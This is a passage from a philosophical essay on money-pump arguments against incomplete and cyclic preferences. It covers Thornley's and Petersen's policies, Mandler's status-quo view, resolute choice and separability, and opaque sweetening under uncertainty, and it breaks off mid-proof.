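A series of swaps can force a myopic agent from X to X− only if the agent strictly prefers what it gets to what it gives up in each swap. Together with its preference for X over X−, these preferences would form a cycle, which strong acyclicity excludes. But a myopic woman could still swap the egg for the album and then pay to swap back, because her preferences permit both swaps.

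In a tree without chance events, one can show in four steps that the dynamic rule protects a naive agent, which picks its plan afresh at each choice:

1. At the start, at least one result in the tree is strongly maximal, by Bradley's theorem. The agent aims for such a result.
2. At the next choice, that result is still available. It is also still strongly maximal, because taking other options away can't create a new reason to strike it out.
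3. So at least one plan is acceptable both now and from the start. The second condition of the rule then excludes every plan that was not acceptable at the start.
4. The same is true at each later choice. The agent therefore ends with a result that was acceptable at the start, which means that it preferred nothing else in the tree.

The agent may change its target on the way, as long as it moves to another result that was acceptable from the beginning. The argument doesn't use transitivity.

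Sophisticated agents are harder to protect from sure losses, because backward induction fails when the agent might take either of two options later. Petersen uses Rabinowicz's 1995 remedy, in which the agent splits the problem into one version for each choice it might make later, solves each version, and compares the solutions. An agent that follows ordinary strong maximality can still suffer a sure loss when it uses this method.

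Suppose the clarinettist can take the law job now or choose later between teaching and the clarinet. Using backward induction, they predict that they would choose the clarinet, so they rule out teaching and compare law only with the clarinet. They don't rank those two, so they may choose law, even though they could have planned to teach, which they prefer to law. The dynamic rule avoids this mistake by requiring them to compare law with every plan available at the start, including those they would never carry out.

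When the tree contains chance events, Petersen represents the agent by a set of utility functions with a single set of probabilities. Each function assigns a plan the average value of its results across the possible events. The agent's preferences must also stay the same as it moves through the tree. Under these conditions, the agent would have accepted earlier any plan that it accepts later, and it still accepts any plan that it accepted earlier and can still carry out.

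Naive agents need one more condition, that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition fails when, for example, someone puts money in a transparent box only if they predict that the agent will act in a certain way after looking inside. Naive agents with complete preferences need the same condition, so the need for it doesn't come from having unranked options. Sophisticated agents don't need it. Resolute agents need no separate theorem because they carry out a plan that was acceptable at the start.

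For trees with chance events, the guarantee applies to plans rather than their results. An agent may still end up with less than it could have kept if an unlucky event occurs, as can anyone who accepts a reasonable gamble. Which gambles are reasonable for an agent with preferential gaps is a separate question. But for trees without chance events, Petersen's results show that an agent can have such gaps, look ahead, respect all its strict preferences and never follow a dominated plan.

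### A two-cent pump against intransitive preferences

One might expect an exploiter to do better against the clarinettist than against the woman, because the clarinettist's preferences are intransitive. A critic of Thornley's article proposed a money pump to exploit them. It starts with a free choice between the clarinet and law, then charges anyone who chose law a penny to switch to teaching and another penny to switch from teaching to the clarinet.

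Thornley replies that this fails if the clarinettist sees the whole tree. They know they would pay the last penny, because they prefer the clarinet to teaching, and the penny before that, because they prefer teaching to law. Choosing law would therefore leave them with the clarinet but two cents poorer, so they take the free clarinet.

The second prediction is doubtful. A clarinettist who foresees both payments may stay with law. This plan would avoid a sure loss but would still be dominated, since they could have had teaching for a penny, which they prefer to law.

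The dynamic rule supports Thornley's conclusion without that prediction. The clarinettist prefers the free clarinet to both the clarinet minus two cents and teaching minus a penny, and prefers teaching minus a penny to law. The free clarinet is the only result the rule does not exclude, so they choose it at once.

The critic then changed the example so that the clarinet costs a penny at the first choice. The clarinettist would still take it, because a penny is less than two. But without the later offers, they might have chosen law even if the clarinet were free. The later offers only add options for someone who has chosen law, so the clarinettist seems to be paying to avoid having more options.

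Thornley was inclined to call this behaviour irrational but denied that it is dominated, because in both cases the clarinettist avoids ending up with something they like less than another available result. I think this is correct. The behaviour is also less strange than it looks, because the later offers make it possible to teach for a penny, which the clarinettist prefers to law, and this gives them a new reason against law. Someone may still think that paying to avoid options is bad enough to justify requiring transitivity, but this goes beyond the objection to dominated plans.

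The pump is more effective if the clarinettist doesn't know about the later offers. Thornley's policy would still prevent the loss, because it rules out teaching, which is worse than the clarinet they turned down. But they would then have to stay with law even though they prefer teaching. Thornley later became less confident that advanced artificial agents would know in advance what trades they would be offered, and accepted that this may give some reason to expect their preferences to be transitive.

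### Keeping what one has

The economist Michael Mandler had reached similar conclusions about human choices much earlier. *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001) argues that rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both. In *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), Mandler explains this by distinguishing two meanings of "preference". An agent can have incomplete preferences without being harmed if the word means its judgments about its own welfare, and intransitive ones if it means whatever its choices reveal.

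The woman's choices show how this can happen. When she owns the egg, she keeps it rather than swap it for the album. When she owns the album, she keeps it rather than swap it for the egg and a dollar. But she would choose the egg and a dollar over the egg alone. An economist who took each choice to reveal a preference would conclude that her preferences are cyclic. Yet nobody can make money from her this way, because she swaps only for something she judges better. Mandler (2005) discusses such patterns in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*.

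Psychologists and economists have long observed that people tend to stick with what they have. Behavioural economists usually explain this by letting a person's preferences change with their possessions. *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler, 2004) objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several agents, so we can no longer tell whether a decision made the person better or worse off. Unchanging but incomplete preferences can explain the same behaviour. On this account, the behaviour is consistent with self-interest, so there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

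Suppose someone doesn't rank a mug against any amount between $3 and $7. If they stick with what they have unless they are offered something better, they will pay no more than $3 for the mug but won't sell it for less than $7. Economists often find such differences between buying and selling prices, and usually treat them as irrational. On Mandler's view, a sensible person with a preferential gap protects their interests this way.

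An agent who is indifferent between options needs no such protection. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, shows that a series of trades between options an agent is indifferent between never leads to an inferior outcome, whereas a series of trades between options it can't rank may. Behaviour in a single choice can't distinguish the two attitudes. So Gustafsson is right that gaps in preferences create a danger in sequences of choices that indifference doesn't. The dispute is about whether the remedy is to fill the gaps or to trade more carefully.

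In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler recommends refusing any switch to an option that one can't judge against the status quo. He considers this the simplest way to be careful. It is stricter than Thornley's policy, since the woman would never swap the egg for the album. But she doesn't have to know what offers are coming or remember those she has refused. If her strict preferences are transitive, each thing she accepts is better than everything she has held before.

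But this caution can make her miss a gain. Suppose she could swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg and $100. If she judges each offer by itself, she refuses the first swap and never gets the $100. She has avoided a sure loss but followed a dominated plan. Petersen's rule wouldn't let her keep the egg, because she knows from the start that she could have the egg and $100.

The status quo rule also requires the agent to have a status quo option, but in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, the woman may own neither the egg nor the album when she picks a branch. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) use the more general idea of a reference option. In a sequence of choices, this can be the option the agent chose at the previous stage, if it is still available.

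### Coherence with extra steps?

Critics have described Thornley's policy as a hack that imitates coherence. An agent with coherent preferences avoids dominated plans in the same trees without a special policy, and doesn't have to remember what it has turned down. If it accepts only swaps that it considers at least as good as what it has, it never ends up with something worse than it started with, even if every offer is a surprise. To get the same protection, an agent with gaps has to refuse some swaps that its preferences permit.

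This shows that coherent preferences can be more convenient. That may even be a good reason to design an agent with them, if memory and foresight require a lot of resources. But the money-pump argument was supposed to show that an agent with gaps in its preferences is led to a loss, and an agent with enough memory and foresight can avoid that loss.

The policy also doesn't make the agent equivalent to a coherent one. Suppose the woman can choose between the egg, the egg with a dollar, and the album. Both Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule permit the egg with a dollar or the album. A coherent agent that permitted both would have to be indifferent between them, so it would no longer permit the album if another dollar were added to the egg, whereas the woman still would. This doesn't settle whether her actual choices over a long series would come to look like those of a coherent agent.

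*Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) suggests a useful way to describe the extra steps, dividing the theory of rational choice into a theory of preferences and a theory of how to implement them. An agent with gaps can implement its preferences conservatively, by keeping what it has, or through a policy that is arbitrary but consistent. For example, the woman could decide to trade the album for the egg whenever she also gets at least $40, and stick to that price. Her trades would then be consistent, even though she doesn't believe the two differ in value by exactly $40.

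The article argues that the difference between buying and selling prices also arises at the implementation stage. Psychologists usually attribute it to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains when evaluating options. If the article is right, people may instead evaluate the options without ranking them and then keep what they have by default.

Some critics make the stronger claim that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, one could build a similarly capable and often simpler agent with complete preferences. That may be true, but it doesn't give the agent with gaps a reason to fill them. The agent can already avoid every dominated plan in a decision tree it foresees, so filling the gaps would gain it nothing it prefers.

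## Whether past choices may limit present ones

The woman with the egg and the album keeps her dollar because she lets what she has already turned down affect what she takes next. Under Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability, if two agents have the same preferences and face the same remaining choices, the same options are rational for both, however they got there, so rationality can't require her to take her past choices into account.

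Both forcing money pumps rely on separability at the last offer and work backward from there. In the Upfront Money Pump, which gets the coffee drinker to pay a penny for the cup they already have, the last offer is to swap one lump of sugar for three. The drinker prefers three lumps, and under separability nothing else matters. But if an earlier decision to refuse every offer could make it rational to refuse this one too, the drinker could expect to keep one lump for free and would have no reason to pay for it.

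The Precaution Money Pump likewise does not force a loss without separability. If having declined the free album makes it irrational for the woman to pay for it at the last offer, she has no later mistake to protect herself against.

### Sunk costs

The best argument for separability is that an option the agent can no longer have is a sunk cost. As Gustafsson explains in replies to Thornley on the Effective Altruism Forum, this argument doesn't assume that agents forget their past options. After swapping the egg for the album, the woman may remember that she could have kept the egg. But she can no longer have anything she prefers to the egg less a dollar, so she has no reason to rule that option out.

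Separability also makes large problems easier to solve. Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, study a closely related property, under which the best solution of a decision tree does not depend on any larger tree that contains it. This property lets an agent use efficient methods such as backward induction. Suppose an agent makes five choices in a row, each between two options and each followed by a chance event with two possible outcomes. Backward induction takes 341 comparisons, one for each choice point in the tree, whereas an agent that compared whole plans would have more than two billion to consider.

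However, Huntley and Troffaes also find that almost no choice rule except maximizing expected utility has this property in general. Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (1998) explains the conflict using two conditions, separability and dynamic consistency. A dynamically consistent agent still wants, at later points, to continue with the plan that looked best at the start. Agents who maximize expected utility and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule satisfy both conditions. Other agents may have to give one up, and those who keep separability can then foresee that they will abandon their best plan.

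### The case for sticking to a plan

The main defence of resolute choice is Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. According to *Money Pump with Foresight*, McClennen thought that backward induction already protected agents with cyclic preferences, so he saw no need for resolute choice to answer the money pump. Rabinowicz later found a pump that works against agents with foresight.

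An example of Jaffray's shows what resolute choice can achieve. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who dislikes unknown odds prefers a $100 ticket on red to a $100 ticket on black or yellow, even with $2 added. They have two options:

- Take $1 and a ticket that pays $100 on black if a coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails.
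- Toss the coin first and then choose a ticket. After heads, they can have the red ticket, or the black ticket and $2. After tails, they can have the red ticket, or the yellow ticket and $2.

The coin removes the uncertainty about the odds, because the mixed ticket wins with probability one third however many balls are black. A sophisticated agent predicts that after the toss they would choose red either way, which also wins with probability one third. They therefore take the mixed ticket and the dollar. But they could have tossed the coin and taken black after heads and yellow after tails. That plan would have given them the same mixed ticket with $2 instead of $1, so they are a dollar worse off whatever happens.

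A resolute agent gets the extra dollar by sticking to that plan, although after the toss it would rather have the red ticket. McClennen thinks of this as cooperation between the agent's present and future selves. The later self benefits too, because if the coin lands heads it has $2 with its black ticket, instead of the $1 it would have had without cooperation. Jaffray points out that sophisticated choice is the solution game theory gives for players who don't cooperate. Successive selves should find it easier to cooperate than most players do, because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from each other.

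The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability for a similar reason: in some decision problems, only agents who follow a policy chosen in advance do well. Petersen notes that people who work on AI alignment often discuss an informal version of resolute choice called "updatelessness". A standard example, from Derek Parfit, is a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at predicting people will take the hitchhiker to town only if she expects to be paid on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker has nothing to gain by paying. If the hitchhiker would therefore refuse, the driver predicts this and leaves them in the desert.

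In the Upfront Money Pump, the drinker plays the driver's role for themselves. They pay the penny at the first offer only because they predict that they would accept a later one. If they could trust themselves to refuse the later offer, they would end up with one lump for free, which they prefer to paying a penny for it.

Gustafsson grants that this may be a compelling reason to adopt the plan, but denies that it is still a reason to follow the plan at the last offer. By then, the alternative to one lump is three lumps, which the drinker prefers, rather than one lump less a penny. Similarly, the hitchhiker who has reached town is no longer choosing between paying and dying in the desert.

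This reply is convincing if the rationality of a choice depends only on what the choice can still achieve. McClennen thinks it can also depend on the plan the choice belongs to, and on that view the reply assumes what it needs to prove. But the hitchhiker case doesn't refute separability either, since a person might benefit from being someone who sometimes chooses irrationally.

Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, goes further and argues that agents who can't remember the past and plan accordingly are not capable of rational choice at all. Even if this is true, it doesn't refute separability, which allows agents to remember and plan. They can, for example, use their memories to predict what will happen. Separability denies only that a past choice can in itself change what is rational now.

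### Six ways to be resolute

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice looks plausible only until someone explains how it is supposed to work, and distinguishes six versions.

| Approach | What happens when the agent adopts a plan |
|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | It follows the plan even if it prefers not to. |
| Revision | It changes its preferences so that it prefers to follow the plan. |
| Constraint | It becomes unable to depart from the plan. |
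| Second-Order | It keeps its ordinary preferences but also has a preference for steadfastness, which motivates it to follow the plan. |
| Fine-Grained | It cares about sticking to the plan, so the outcomes it compares include whether it did. |
| Conservative | It follows the plan as long as it does not prefer to depart from it. |

The Counter-Preferential Approach is the most straightforward. At the last offer, the drinker wants three lumps but refuses them. Gustafsson objects that choosing against one's own preference is irrational, because the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about. If the drinker still prefers three lumps after taking everything into account, nothing is left to justify refusing them.

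A drinker who follows the Revision Approach no longer wants three lumps, so refusing them is easy. But having to change their preferences to escape the pump suggests that something was wrong with the original ones. In Gustafsson's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". The problem with the Constraint Approach is that deciding to do something doesn't usually make us unable to do anything else.

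Gustafsson also objects to both of these approaches. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast because he had rope. Similarly, if the drinker can alter their preferences or remove their later options, doing so is an additional choice that belongs in the decision tree. We can then suppose that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits for them, so they still face the original money pump.

The axioms apply to an agent's overall preferences, which should already include any preference for steadfastness. So the Second-Order Approach, which seems to leave the drinker's ordinary preferences unchanged, becomes the Fine-Grained Approach, on which the drinker prefers one lump with the plan kept to three lumps with the plan broken. Gustafsson asks why the drinker should care about keeping the plan. Having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, and the drinker preferred three lumps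 to one even when they adopted the plan.

The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. After the coin lands in Abigail's favour, the mother prefers to give the treat to Abigail. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Benjamin the treat after he has lost the toss is a different outcome from giving it to him after he has won.

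That seems right, but it means history can matter when an agent has a good reason to care about it. The objection to the Fine-Grained Approach therefore depends on the claim that an agent can't rationally care about sticking to a plan for its own sake. Even if that claim is false, the approach doesn't help an agent who doesn't care about sticking to a plan.

### What an agent with gaps needs

The Conservative Approach avoids most of these problems. It never requires the agent to choose against a preference, change its preferences, or bind itself in advance. It is also the only one of the six approaches that an agent with preferential gaps needs. If the woman in the Precaution Money Pump plans to refuse every offer, she can refuse the last one and keep the egg, because she doesn't prefer the album less a dollar to the egg.

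Gustafsson identifies this approach with Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down, but the two differ slightly. Suppose the woman has planned to keep the egg and then gets the chance to swap it for the free album. The Conservative Approach requires her to keep the egg, since she doesn't prefer the album, while Thornley's policy allows the swap as long as she doesn't later pay for something she could have had for free.

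Jaffray proposes another limited commitment, called justifiable choice, for agents who violate expected utility theory under uncertainty. The agent considers only steps that belong to at least one undominated strategy, and chooses among them in the sophisticated way. This stops money pumps, because refusing to pay leaves the agent with the same opportunities and more money. When there are chance events, the agent can still end up with a dominated strategy by combining parts of different undominated ones. But in the woman's tree, which has no chance events, justifiable choice removes every option she would have to pay for and leaves her with the free egg and the free album.

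Gustafsson objects to the Conservative Approach because departing from the plan doesn't seem irrational. At the last offer, the woman can keep the egg or pay a dollar for the album. When she made her plan, she presumably decided against paying for the album because she could have it for free. She no longer can, so this reason no longer applies. If she pays now, refusing the free album was a mistake, but that doesn't make paying now irrational.

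The Conservative Approach conflicts with separability only if it is a requirement of rationality, so this objection doesn't apply if the woman follows it merely as a habit. She then keeps her dollar, and she can't be criticized on grounds of separability at the last offer, because separability permits her to keep the egg. But the habit alone doesn't answer the argument for precaution. If paying at the last offer would be rationally acceptable, Gustafsson's other premises still imply that she should not have risked getting there. To reject that conclusion while keeping those premises, she has to say that paying would be irrational because of what she turned down.

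That claim is more plausible here than for the drinker, since she gives up nothing by basing her choice on her earlier ones. Gustafsson replies that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify her policy, since she could also avoid them by having complete preferences. But the policy requires only that she remember what she has declined, whereas she can't simply decide to have complete preferences, because she would need to form a judgment about the egg and the album that she doesn't now hold.

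### What an agent with cyclic preferences needs

The coffee drinker has a harder problem, because if they choose directly among one, two and three lumps, they will prefer another cup to whichever one they take. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that this alone shows that cyclic preferences are irrational, without the series of trades. Piper disagrees, arguing that a single choice can't reveal a cycle because the cup someone takes is by definition the one they most prefer. But this assumes that preferences are only what choices reveal. If preferences are judgments or dispositions to rank pairs of options, the drinker can have all three before choosing a cup.

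It doesn't follow that every choice among the three is irrational. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, a preference between two options concerns only which of them is worth choosing when there are no others. A cycle is "benign" if at least one option is still worth choosing from the whole set, and "vicious" if none is. For example, one might think all three options are equally worth choosing when a cycle comes from majority voting. If the drinker's cycle is benign, they can choose a plan and be resolute about it, but if it is vicious, they can't rationally choose a plan at all.

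Even with a benign cycle, every plan in the Upfront Money Pump is dominated in the sense that the drinker prefers the result of another plan. A is one lump, B is two lumps, C is three lumps, and A− is one lump minus a penny. The last column assumes that the drinker can count on following the rest of the plan.

| Plan | Result | A result they prefer | Where the plan goes against their preference |
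|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first offer | A− | A | Nowhere |
| Accept the second offer | B | A | At the first offer, where they prefer A− to B |
| Accept the third offer | C | B | At the second offer, where they prefer B to C |
| Refuse every offer | A | C | At the third offer, where they prefer C to A |

Only the first of these plans leads to a sure loss, and it is the only one that never goes against the drinker's preferences. To avoid the loss, they have to go against a preference once. To keep the cup they brought, they must refuse three lumps at the last offer, although they would rather have three than one. The other two refusals fit their preferences. If they know they will refuse three lumps, the second offer is a choice between two lumps and one, and they prefer one. The first offer is then a choice between paying a penny for one lump and having it for free.

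The Conservative Approach can't produce that last refusal, because the drinker prefers to depart from the plan. Justifiable choice doesn't help either, because every plan is dominated. Thornley's policy makes the drinker keep one lump in this tree. Once they have refused to pay the penny, it rules out two lumps, which they like less than A−. Once they have turned down two lumps, it rules out three, which they like less than two. But the policy goes against one of the drinker's preferences here. Thornley's proof that it never does so assumes that strict preferences are transitive.

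Resolute choice also works in the tree Gustafsson designed to defeat self-regulating agents, where the drinker has a ticket for a random cup. The drinker refuses to pay the exploiter to go away, and then refuses to swap cups, even though they would prefer the swap whichever cup they got. More generally, a drinker who resolves never to trade can't lose money to an exploiter, but they have to stick to this even when a trade would get them something they prefer.

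So an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid a sure loss, but this takes a stronger kind of resolve than an agent with gaps needs. The drinker's resolve may still be worth having, because in the version of the pump that begins by charging more than a million dollars, they can keep the money by accepting less sugar than they would like. Gustafsson would say that this makes it useful to be resolute but doesn't make it rational to refuse the sugar at the end.

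### What rationality requires and what agents will do

That answer is about rationality, whereas the drinker may only want to know whether they will lose the money. The two sides often talk past each other because they don't separate what rationality requires from what an agent will do. Thornley mainly asks whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. Gustafsson sees no reason why the case for separability should be weaker for artificial agents than for others. That is a fair reply if the issue is what rationality requires of them, but it doesn't show that their choices will satisfy separability.

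To settle what rationality requires, we would need to know whether a past choice can be a reason for a present one even when it changes nothing the agent cares about. The two sides already agree about what happens in money pumps with and without separability, so more of them won't help. A better test would be a case with no exploiter in which sticking to a plan is clearly right and we can't explain this by describing the outcomes more finely. The urn example comes close, but someone who accepts separability can blame the agent's dislike of unknown odds instead.

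There are also alternatives to McClennen's and Gustafsson's positions. *Money Pump with Foresight* argues that rationality applies to actions locally and so doesn't require resoluteness, but it also denies that being open to exploitation proves cyclic preferences irrational. For agents who violate expected utility theory, especially the independence axiom, *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (Rabinowicz 2020) favours wise choice, a policy that lies between sophisticated and resolute choice and doesn't assume separability.

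Experiments can test whether an agent lets its past choices limit its present ones. One could let it swap the egg for the album and then offer it the egg back for the album plus a dollar. In other trials, one could start it with the album and make the same offer. If it never pays after giving up the egg but sometimes pays when it starts with the album, its past choices are limiting its present ones. Further trials could test whether it still does this in large decision trees, where comparing whole plans takes a lot of computation, and whether it will act against a strict preference to keep to a plan.

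Evidence that agents avoid repeated losses does not show how they avoid them. Gustafsson cites a finding by Hal Arkes and colleagues that people do not let themselves be continuously money pumped, but does not see this as a problem for the money-pump argument. On this view, people who escape by revising their preferences have learned the argument's lesson. But people might also have escaped by keeping their preferences and sticking to a plan, or by no longer dealing with the exploiter.

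## What counts as dominated when outcomes are uncertain

Most of the decision trees so far contained no chance events. Each plan in those trees led to a single outcome, and a plan was dominated if the agent preferred the outcome of another. With chance events, a plan leads to a prospect, which is a probability distribution over outcomes, so whether the plan is dominated depends on which prospects the agent prefers. Several simple rules help to settle this. They never conflict for agents with complete preferences, but they can for agents with preferential gaps, so the same plan can be dominated under one rule and acceptable under another.

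### Two boxes and a dollar

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight to decide which of two closed boxes holds the Fabergé egg and which holds the wedding album. The woman who doesn't rank the egg against the album then sees them add a dollar to the left box. She may take one box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | The egg and a dollar (A+) | The album and a dollar (B+) |
| Right box | The album (B) | The egg (A) |

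Hare devised this kind of problem, which philosophers call opaque sweetening because the agent can't see which item the dollar sweetens. Whether the coin landed heads or tails, the woman has no preference between what is in the left box and what is in the right. Yet both boxes give her an even chance of the egg and an even chance of the album, and only the left one adds a dollar.

The dispute turns on the following principles, in which a state is one way the uncertain facts could turn out, here heads or tails:

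- Statewise dominance: one gamble dominates another if the agent likes its outcome at least as much in every state, and more in at least one.
- Stochastic dominance: one gamble dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something the agent likes at least as much as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to.
- Statewise maximality: an agent need not prefer one gamble to another if there is no state in which it prefers the first gamble's outcome.

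The left box stochastically dominates the right one, although it doesn't dominate state by state, because she can't rank the contents in either state. Each box gives her one chance in two of something at least as good as the egg, and the same chance of something at least as good as the album, but only the left box can give her something as good as the egg with a dollar. If rational preferences must respect stochastic dominance, she prefers the left box, and taking the right one is a dominated plan. If statewise maximality is correct, she may have no preference, in which case neither plan is dominated.

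Lederman (2023) explains in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that the usual definition of stochastic dominance must be changed when some outcomes are unranked. Suppose someone can't rank two apples against two oranges. One gamble gives a 70% chance of two apples and two oranges, and otherwise nothing. Another gives equal chances of two apples, two oranges, or two of each. By the definition above, the first gamble dominates the second because it offers a 70% chance of at least two apples, against 67%, and the same for oranges. But it also has a 30% chance of leaving the person with nothing, which is worse than any outcome of the second gamble. The revised definition splits both gambles into pieces and pairs each piece of one with an equally likely piece of the other. The first gamble dominates only if each of its pieces is at least as good as its partner and at least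 one is better. The left box meets this stricter definition because the egg with a dollar can be paired with the egg, and the album with a dollar with the album.

### The case for taking the dollar

Hare gave two arguments for the left box. The first is that the woman knows of a reason to take it, the dollar, and of no reason to take the right box. The second compares her choice with a simpler one. Suppose there is only one closed box, which contains the egg or the album depending on a coin toss, and she may take it with or without an extra dollar. Obviously she should take the dollar. Taking it gives her the same chance of each outcome as the left box, and declining it gives her the same chances as the right box. So if only her chances matter, she should take the left box too.

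Hare's own theory, prospectism, also implies that she should choose the left box. On the two completions used in the Precaution Money Pump, the egg is worth 10 and the album 8, or the other way round, and a dollar is worth 0.1. The left box is then worth 9.1 on both completions and the right box 9. The left box is worth more on every other completion too, because both boxes offer the same chances of the egg and the album and differ only by the dollar. Her preferences leave open whether the egg is better than the album, but she doesn't have to settle that to choose between the boxes.

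### The case that either box is permissible

Hare also saw the appeal of the opposite view. If the woman could look inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them, and it seems odd to require her to have one just because she can't look.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits any action whose outcome is no worse than the alternatives in any state. It is statewise maximality applied to choices instead of preferences, and it permits either box. They think the comparison with the single box fails, because there the dollar makes her better off whatever the box contains. To show that this explains our judgment, they change the odds. Suppose the single box contains the egg if a die lands on six and the album otherwise. She should still take the dollar. But if a six puts the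 egg in the left of two boxes, and any other number puts the album there, prospectism permits her to take either box.

They regard this as a mismatch between prospectism and the intuition behind it. But the change in the verdict makes sense. The right box now gives her five chances in six of the egg and the left box only one, so how the egg compares with the album matters again. If she values the egg at 10 and the album at 8, the right box is worth about 9.67 and the left about 8.43. The left box no longer stochastically dominates the right.

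Their objection to the first argument is more successful. Someone whose house has burnt down will receive a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop, and can't rank the two. A coin flip determines which voucher goes in which of two boxes, and one box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, each box also gets a suit, and the casual voucher is in the box without the dollar. The person badly wants to have both a suit and the casual voucher.

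The person should take the box without the dollar, because it has an even chance of containing the combination they want most. Counting reasons item by item would favor the box with the dollar, since both boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, so one can't always count reasons that way. The argument from chances still holds, because the box with the dollar has no chance of containing anything as good as that combination and so doesn't stochastically dominate the other box.

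Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, reaches the same verdict as Bales and colleagues by asking what decision theory is for. A donor wants to deliver cash to either a meals programme or an arts programme, and neither would be a better use of the money. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would welcome a lift. Schoenfield thinks the donor doesn't have to go east, because the donor knows that neither direction will lead to a better outcome than the other. Schoenfield argues that we care about expected value only because it helps us get things of value, and that a theory that demands more has an "expected-value fetish".

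Many people feel that the donor should help the traveller. Schoenfield's explanation is that we can rarely rule out that two options are exactly equal, or that one is better, and in those cases a small benefit does count. Whether Hare is right that there is no special reason to go west depends on how we describe reasons. Helping whichever programme is in the west is a reason to go west but not to go east.

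This is the best case for permissiveness, but it is more convincing for a single choice than for a policy. Suppose the woman faces the boxes twice, and the coin lands heads once and tails once. If she takes the right box both times, she gets an egg and an album, whereas taking the left box both times would get her the same things plus two dollars. Always taking the right box therefore leaves her two dollars worse off, even though she never chose something worse than what was in the other box.

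### An argument from broken china

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that if gaps are permissible, which they doubt, rationality requires the woman to prefer the left box. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) reached the same conclusion.

They first deal with the appeal to a better-informed self. Suppose one ticket gives her the egg with a dollar on heads and the egg alone on tails, and another does the reverse. She knows that she will prefer one of the tickets once she learns how the coin landed, but she should be indifferent between them now. Or suppose that she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and the odds are poor. However the coin lands, her informed self would rather have placed one of the bets than none, but she may still be required not to bet. So she can't adopt every attitude that she knows her informed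 self would have, and the appeal needs an explanation of why the lack of a preference is different.

They also accept that decision theory should serve our concern for outcomes, but think that this is a reason to choose the left box. Suppose the boxes contain a career in law, which pays better, and a career in poetry, which is more fulfilling. Each box offers an even chance of the more fulfilling career, so the boxes are equally good for fulfilment, and the one with the extra dollar is better for pay. They attribute an "overall-ranking fetish" to anyone who ignores this advantage because no final outcome ranks higher overall.

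Their positive argument uses three assumptions. The first is transitivity. The second is the Sure-Thing Principle, which allows an agent comparing two gambles to ignore any state in which both gambles have the same outcome. The third concerns a fair coin that decides which of two items the agent gets. If one item is at least as good as the other in every respect, the agent should not mind which item goes with heads and which with tails.

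Now add a broken cup, which the woman considers worse than the egg and the album in every respect, and three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Egg | Album | Cup |
| Second | Cup | Album | Egg |
| Third | Album | Cup | Egg |
| Fourth | Album | Egg | Cup |

From each row to the next, one state keeps its outcome, and in the other two the cup swaps with the egg or the album. She can ignore the state that stays the same, and she doesn't mind the swap. So she is indifferent between neighbouring rows and, by transitivity, between the first gamble and the fourth. Both of these give her the cup in state 3, so she can ignore that state too. The other two states give her an even chance of the egg or the album, and the two gambles differ only in which state brings which. She therefore doesn't mind which side of a coin brings the egg and which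 the album.

Suppose there were a third box that contained the egg if the coin landed heads and the album if it landed tails. The right box has them the other way round, and she is indifferent between these two boxes. The left box is a dollar better than the imaginary box in both states, so she must prefer the left box to the right.

Someone who wants to permit either box has to reject one of the assumptions. It is hard to believe that a person could reasonably care which side of a fair coin brings the egg and which the broken cup. Transitivity is also hard to give up, but *Hard Choices Made Harder* suggests that something plausible has to go. It develops Hare's puzzle into a proof that no decision theory for agents with preference gaps can satisfy all of a handful of plausible constraints. The Sure-Thing Principle is perhaps the assumption most open to doubt. It is closely related to independence,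 which has a surprising consequence for agents with gaps.

### Negative Dominance and independence

Lederman introduces an axiom called Negative Dominance. Under this axiom, an agent that strictly prefers a gamble f to a gamble g must strictly prefer at least one possible outcome of f to at least one possible outcome of g. For complete preferences, this amounts to the undisputed rule that an agent must like g at least as much as f if it likes every possible outcome of g at least as much as every possible outcome of f.

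Negative Dominance is weaker than statewise maximality because it lets us compare outcomes from different states. The woman prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, so the axiom allows her to prefer the left box even though those two outcomes never occur in the same state.

Lederman's example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges. Let (x, y) stand for gaining x apples and y oranges, with negative numbers for losses. The consumer prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0), which changes nothing, but can't rank (4, −2) or (−2, 4) against (0, 0). A coin flip between those two trades gives them one extra apple and one extra orange on average. But Negative Dominance forbids them from preferring the coin flip to (0, 0), because they prefer neither trade to (0, 0).

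To show that independence nevertheless requires the preference, Lederman assumes that more of one fruit and no less of the other is always better, and that a gamble in which only one fruit varies is worth its average. By independence, swapping part of a gamble for something equally good changes nothing, and swapping it for something better improves the gamble. The proof then goes as follows:

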